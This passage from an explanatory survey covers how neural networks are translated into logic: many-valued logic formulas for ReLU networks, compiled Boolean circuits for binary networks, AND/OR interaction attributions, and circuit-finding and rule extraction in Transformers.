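2. Remove x₃ from clip(x₃ − x₂). What remains is −x₂, which again has a clipped value of 0. The result is x₃ ⊙ clip(1 − x₂), and clip(1 − x₂) is NOT x₂.

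3. Put the parts together. The unit equals x₁ ⊙ (x₃ ⊙ NOT x₂).

With x₁ = 0.9, x₂ = 0.3 and x₃ = 0.8, the unit outputs 0.4. In the formula, NOT x₂ is 0.7, x₃ ⊙ 0.7 is 0.5, and x₁ ⊙ 0.5 is 0.4. If the inputs can only be 0 or 1, the formula becomes the ordinary rule "x₁ AND x₃ AND NOT x₂", which subset search would find for the corresponding threshold unit.

Larger weights produce formulas that are harder to read. A weight of 2 becomes x ⊕ x, which is min(1, 2x) and not simply x. Zhang and Bölcskei use the example

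(x ⊕ x) ⊙ NOT (x ⊙ x),

which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Someone who read ⊕ and ⊙ as ordinary OR and AND would simplify this to "x AND NOT x", a contradiction, even though the formula is completely true at 0.5.

The AND in Snyder and Vishwanath's circuit comes from a minimum, which also differs from ⊙. For truth values of 0.6 and 0.7, the minimum is 0.6, while 0.6 ⊙ 0.7 is 0.3. The logic can build minimums and maximums from its basic operations, so it can also express the max-min form behind the circuit. However, the circuit discards amounts at its atoms, while a many-valued formula carries them through to the output.

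An exact formula can be long. If the absolute values of a unit's weights add up to m, its formula may mention inputs up to 2ᵐ − 1 times. This limit is 7 for the unit above, although its formula needs only three mentions. When m is 20, the limit is over a million. Substituting each layer's formulas into those of the next layer then multiplies the lengths.

The network's arrangement also affects the formula's length. Each time the rise-and-fall function is fed into itself, it produces a sawtooth with more teeth. With s copies of the function, a deep network that keeps this structure gives a formula with 4ˢ mentions of x. A network that computes the same sawtooth with one hidden layer gives a formula whose length grows like 2 to the power 2ˢ⁺¹. For s = 3, these expressions equal 64 and 65,536, although the second is a growth rate, not an exact length. Depth can therefore shorten a many-valued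 formula, whereas it usually lengthens flat rule sets.

In further tests, Zhang and Bölcskei generated random formulas, built deep networks from them, and extracted formulas from those networks. The extracted formulas were almost as short as the originals. This shows that extraction can recover logical structure when it is present, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces such structure, since each network was built from a short formula.

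Trained networks rarely have whole-number weights unless training enforces them. The method handles other weights by adding an operation that multiplies a truth value by a constant between 0 and 1. For example, a clipped unit with weights 1/√2 and −2 becomes (x₁/√2) ⊙ NOT (x₂ ⊕ x₂). The translation can therefore be applied to trained networks, but their formulas will contain many numerical constants.

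*Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Neural Networks by Many-Valued Logic* (Zhang and Bölcskei, February 2026) uses the same logic to relate different networks that compute the same function. Earlier work relied mostly on changes within a single layer, such as doubling a unit's incoming weights and constant while halving its outgoing weights. Such changes can't turn R(1 − R(1 − x)) into R(x) − R(x − 1), although the two are equal for every x, because the first has two layers of ReLUs and the second has one.

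The logic's axioms fill this gap. For networks with whole-number weights and constants, and with inputs and output between 0 and 1, the 2026 theorem guarantees that applying the axioms can turn any network into any other that computes the same function. One example is a network with two hidden layers whose formula is

(NOT x ⊙ NOT x) ⊙ (x ⊙ y).

Moving the brackets brings NOT x and x together. Since NOT x ⊙ x is always 0, and anything combined with 0 by ⊙ is 0, the network always outputs 0. The theorem guarantees that a finite sequence of such steps exists but sets no limit on its length, so finding one could be difficult.

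### Circuits that make counting easy

Rewriting each threshold unit as Boolean logic turns a network with True/False inputs into an exactly equivalent Boolean circuit. As the satisfiability example showed, it can still be hard to tell whether any input makes the circuit True. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) therefore compiles the circuit into a form that makes many questions about it easy to answer.

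They give the example of a unit with weights of 1.15 for A, 0.95 for B and −1.05 for C, which is on when the weighted sum is at least 0.52. It is equivalent to

(NOT C AND (A OR B)) OR (C AND A AND B).

The two sides of the main OR can't both be True, because one requires C to be True and the other requires it to be False. A program can therefore count the inputs that turn the unit on by counting those that satisfy each side and adding the results. Three combinations of A and B satisfy the first side and one satisfies the second, so the unit is on for four of the eight inputs.

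In a compiled circuit, no input satisfies more than one branch of an OR, and the branches of an AND share no variables. A single pass through the circuit can therefore count the inputs that satisfy it, adding at each OR and multiplying at each AND. If the branches of an OR overlapped, addition would count some inputs twice.

The compilation begins with a decision diagram for each unit, which tests the inputs in a fixed order. *BDD4BNN*, a 2021 framework for a similar type of network, writes a node that tests x as (x AND one branch) OR (NOT x AND the other branch). A decision diagram is therefore also an AND/OR circuit. Shi and colleagues then combine the units' diagrams, working from the inputs to the output.

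Compiling even one unit is NP-hard in general, but small whole-number weights make it easier. After testing some of the inputs, a program only needs to store the running total, and such weights produce few different totals. For n inputs, the diagram's size is at most proportional to n × W, where W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. For the 21-input majority vote, n × W is 21 × 32 = 672, far below the number of ANDs in the vote's DNF.

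The program can turn decimal weights into whole numbers by multiplying them by a power of ten and dropping the remaining decimals, but each extra digit makes W about ten times as large. The resulting circuit is exact only for the unit with the truncated weights. Shi and colleagues tested this on a single unit that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones using 256 pixels as inputs. It was right about 97.8% of the time with one digit of precision and 98.6% with two. With five digits, all ten attempts ran out of memory.

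For the main experiments, they compiled small convolutional networks without shortening the weights. The networks had two convolutional layers and distinguished two digits in black-and-white images of 16 × 16 pixels. They trained the networks with sigmoid units and then replaced these with threshold units, so the circuits describe the networks with threshold units.

The network for zeros and ones had 98.74% accuracy, and its circuit had 5,900 nodes and 28,735 links. The circuit is far too large to read, but small for an exact description of how the network labels all 2²⁵⁶ possible images.

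The circuit can produce short rules for single decisions. For one image of a zero, the researchers found three pixels such that, if all three are white, the network answers "zero" whatever the other 253 look like. This rule is perfectly faithful to the network, but it describes a zero poorly and exposes a weakness. When the researchers kept the three white pixels and filled in the rest to look like a one, the network still answered "zero".

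They also measured how many pixel flips it takes to change the label. The next table compares two networks with the same architecture, trained from different random starting points to distinguish ones from twos.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Nodes in the circuit | 1,298 | 203 |
| Average flips needed, all possible images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
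| Average flips needed, test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |
| Flips needed for the most robust image | 27 | 13 |

The accuracies are close, but the second network is much easier to fool. The averages over all possible images would be impossible to calculate by trying every image. But they are less relevant to real use than the averages over test images, because almost all of the 2²⁵⁶ images look like random noise.

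The compiled circuit also makes it easy to check whether the network ignores a pixel and whether turning a pixel on can push the label in only one direction. Finding the average number of flips is harder because it requires combining circuits repeatedly, which can still take exponential time. All of these advantages depend on first compiling the network, so the difficulty has moved to that step.

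### Masked copies of one example

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University uses AND and OR to describe how a network responds to one example when parts of that example are masked. He, Zhang and colleagues describe the method in *Technical Report* (2025). It replaces each masked input with a baseline value, such as that input's average over many examples. An example with n inputs has 2ⁿ masked versions, including the original and the fully masked one.

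The network's score is the log odds it gives the correct class. An AND interaction adds its weight to this score if all the inputs in its set are unmasked, and an OR interaction does so if at least one input in its set is unmasked. According to the matching theorem, there are weights for which these contributions plus a constant equal the network's score on every masked version of the input.

This invented example has two words, "not" and "good". The first two columns show how masking changes the network's score, and the others show two ways to match it.

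| Unmasked words | Score | Using only ANDs | Using only ORs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "not" | −1 | −1 | −4 + 3 |
| "good" | 2 | 2 | −1 + 3 |
| Both | −2 | −1 + 2 − 3 | −4 − 1 + 3 |

In the AND version, "not" has a weight of −1, "good" has 2, and the pair has −3. In the OR version, the weights are −4, −1 and 3. Both match all four scores, and so do many mixtures of the two. He and colleagues choose the mixture with the smallest total of absolute weights. The total is 6 for the AND version and 8 for the OR version, so AND is better by that measure, but the network's outputs alone don't determine which connective is right.

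The theorem also applies only to this example. A different sentence would need its own weights, and the theorem doesn't cover changes other than masking, such as replacing "good" with "great".

A more basic objection is that such a match is always possible. The AND interactions alone, counting the constant, provide one adjustable number for each masked version, so they can match any list of scores, including random ones or those of an untrained network. An exact match is therefore no evidence that a network uses AND and OR to reach its answers.

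The group replies that trained networks need very few interactions. He and colleagues cite an earlier proof by Ren and others that, for most well-trained networks with n inputs, the number of interactions with a weight above a cut-off τ is of the order of nᵖ/τ. They give an empirical range of 0.9 to 1.2 for p, so the number grows roughly in proportion to n. With 20 inputs, nᵖ is between about 15 and 36, while there are about two million possible interactions. The actual number also depends on τ and on an unspecified constant, so the formula gives only a growth rate. Once the program drops the weaker interactions, it matches the network only approximately.

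This is a better argument than the matching theorem, because random scores would generally need nearly all the interactions. But some of the sparsity may come from the method, which looks for the mixture with the smallest total weight. Running the same method on an untrained network and on shuffled scores would show how much comes from training.

He and colleagues also test whether interactions carry over to another network. They train a second network on the test data and count an interaction as generalizable if it is above the cut-off in both networks and has the same sign. They report that early training removes many interactions that fail this test and adds simple ones that pass it. Later training adds more complex interactions, which pass less often, and the gap between training and test error grows. The matching theorem does not imply that two separately trained networks will share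 interactions, so finding shared ones is better evidence that the interactions reflect something the networks learned.

Even then, the result is a weighted vote among logical conditions, closer to one of MofN's weighted rules than to a circuit of sub-classifiers. Calculating all the weights exactly also requires a score for every masked version, so a 30-word sentence needs over a billion runs if each word is a separate input.

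### Gates and rules in language models

Researchers who study Transformers also use the word "circuit", but they mean a subset of a model's components and links that performs a particular task. They usually find these links by intervening on them. Noising starts from a normal run and corrupts links to see which ones matter, while denoising starts from a corrupted run and restores links.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) shows that three existing methods for finding circuits each miss some kinds of logic. ACDC removes links one at a time, EAP estimates each link's effect with a linear approximation, and EdgePruning learns which links to keep. The experiment tested them on a toy Transformer with one layer and two attention heads, the components that pass information between words. Its activation function and constants were set by hand so that the two heads' outputs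 fed into an AND gate, an OR gate or an ADDER gate, in which each input adds to the result.

| Gate | Links found by noising | Links found by denoising |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Both | One with ACDC or EdgePruning, none with EAP |
| OR | One with ACDC or EdgePruning, none with EAP | Both |
| ADDER | Both | Both |

If both inputs of an OR gate are on, corrupting one changes nothing because the other keeps the gate on. ACDC therefore removes the first link it tests and keeps the second, which the gate now depends on. EAP scores each link while the other is still in place, so it misses both. With an AND gate, the same problem arises when inputs are restored instead of corrupted, because restoring only one of the two doesn't turn the gate on.

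A circuit found by noising alone can therefore leave out a backup route that the model would use if the first route failed. Because the researchers put the gates into the model, this experiment tests whether search methods can recover known logic and doesn't show how often trained language models contain such gates. The categories describe how an output responds to corrupting or restoring links, so a pair of links that behaves like an AND gate on one set of prompts could behave differently on another.

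*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) comes closer to traditional rule extraction. An attention head compares a query from the current word with keys from earlier words and passes on information from those that match well. The method uses a simple heuristic to find each head's most important query-key combinations and writes them as rules. One example is the skip-gram rule "Vancouver … speaks → English", where the two words on the left can be far apart. The method also produces absence rules, in which an earlier word keeps the head's output feature from becoming active.

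The researchers chose the form of these rules in advance, but the words in them come from the model. They tested the rules by using them to predict whether a feature was active. As they allowed more query-key pairs per feature, they measured precision (the share of predicted activations that were real) and recall (the share of real activations that the rules predicted). This tests fidelity to a part of the model more directly than NeuroLogic's experiment on tweets, which compared accuracies.

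The rules are most direct in the first layer, where each input corresponds to a single word or word fragment. In later layers, a rule's conditions are features from the previous layer, so a reader needs the earlier rules to interpret them, as with hidden units in a layered rule set. The right-hand side of a rule is also less certain, because the method doesn't formally describe what an output feature means. Most Transformers also have fully connected layers between their attention layers. Ignoring these layers still gives rules, but only approximate ones.
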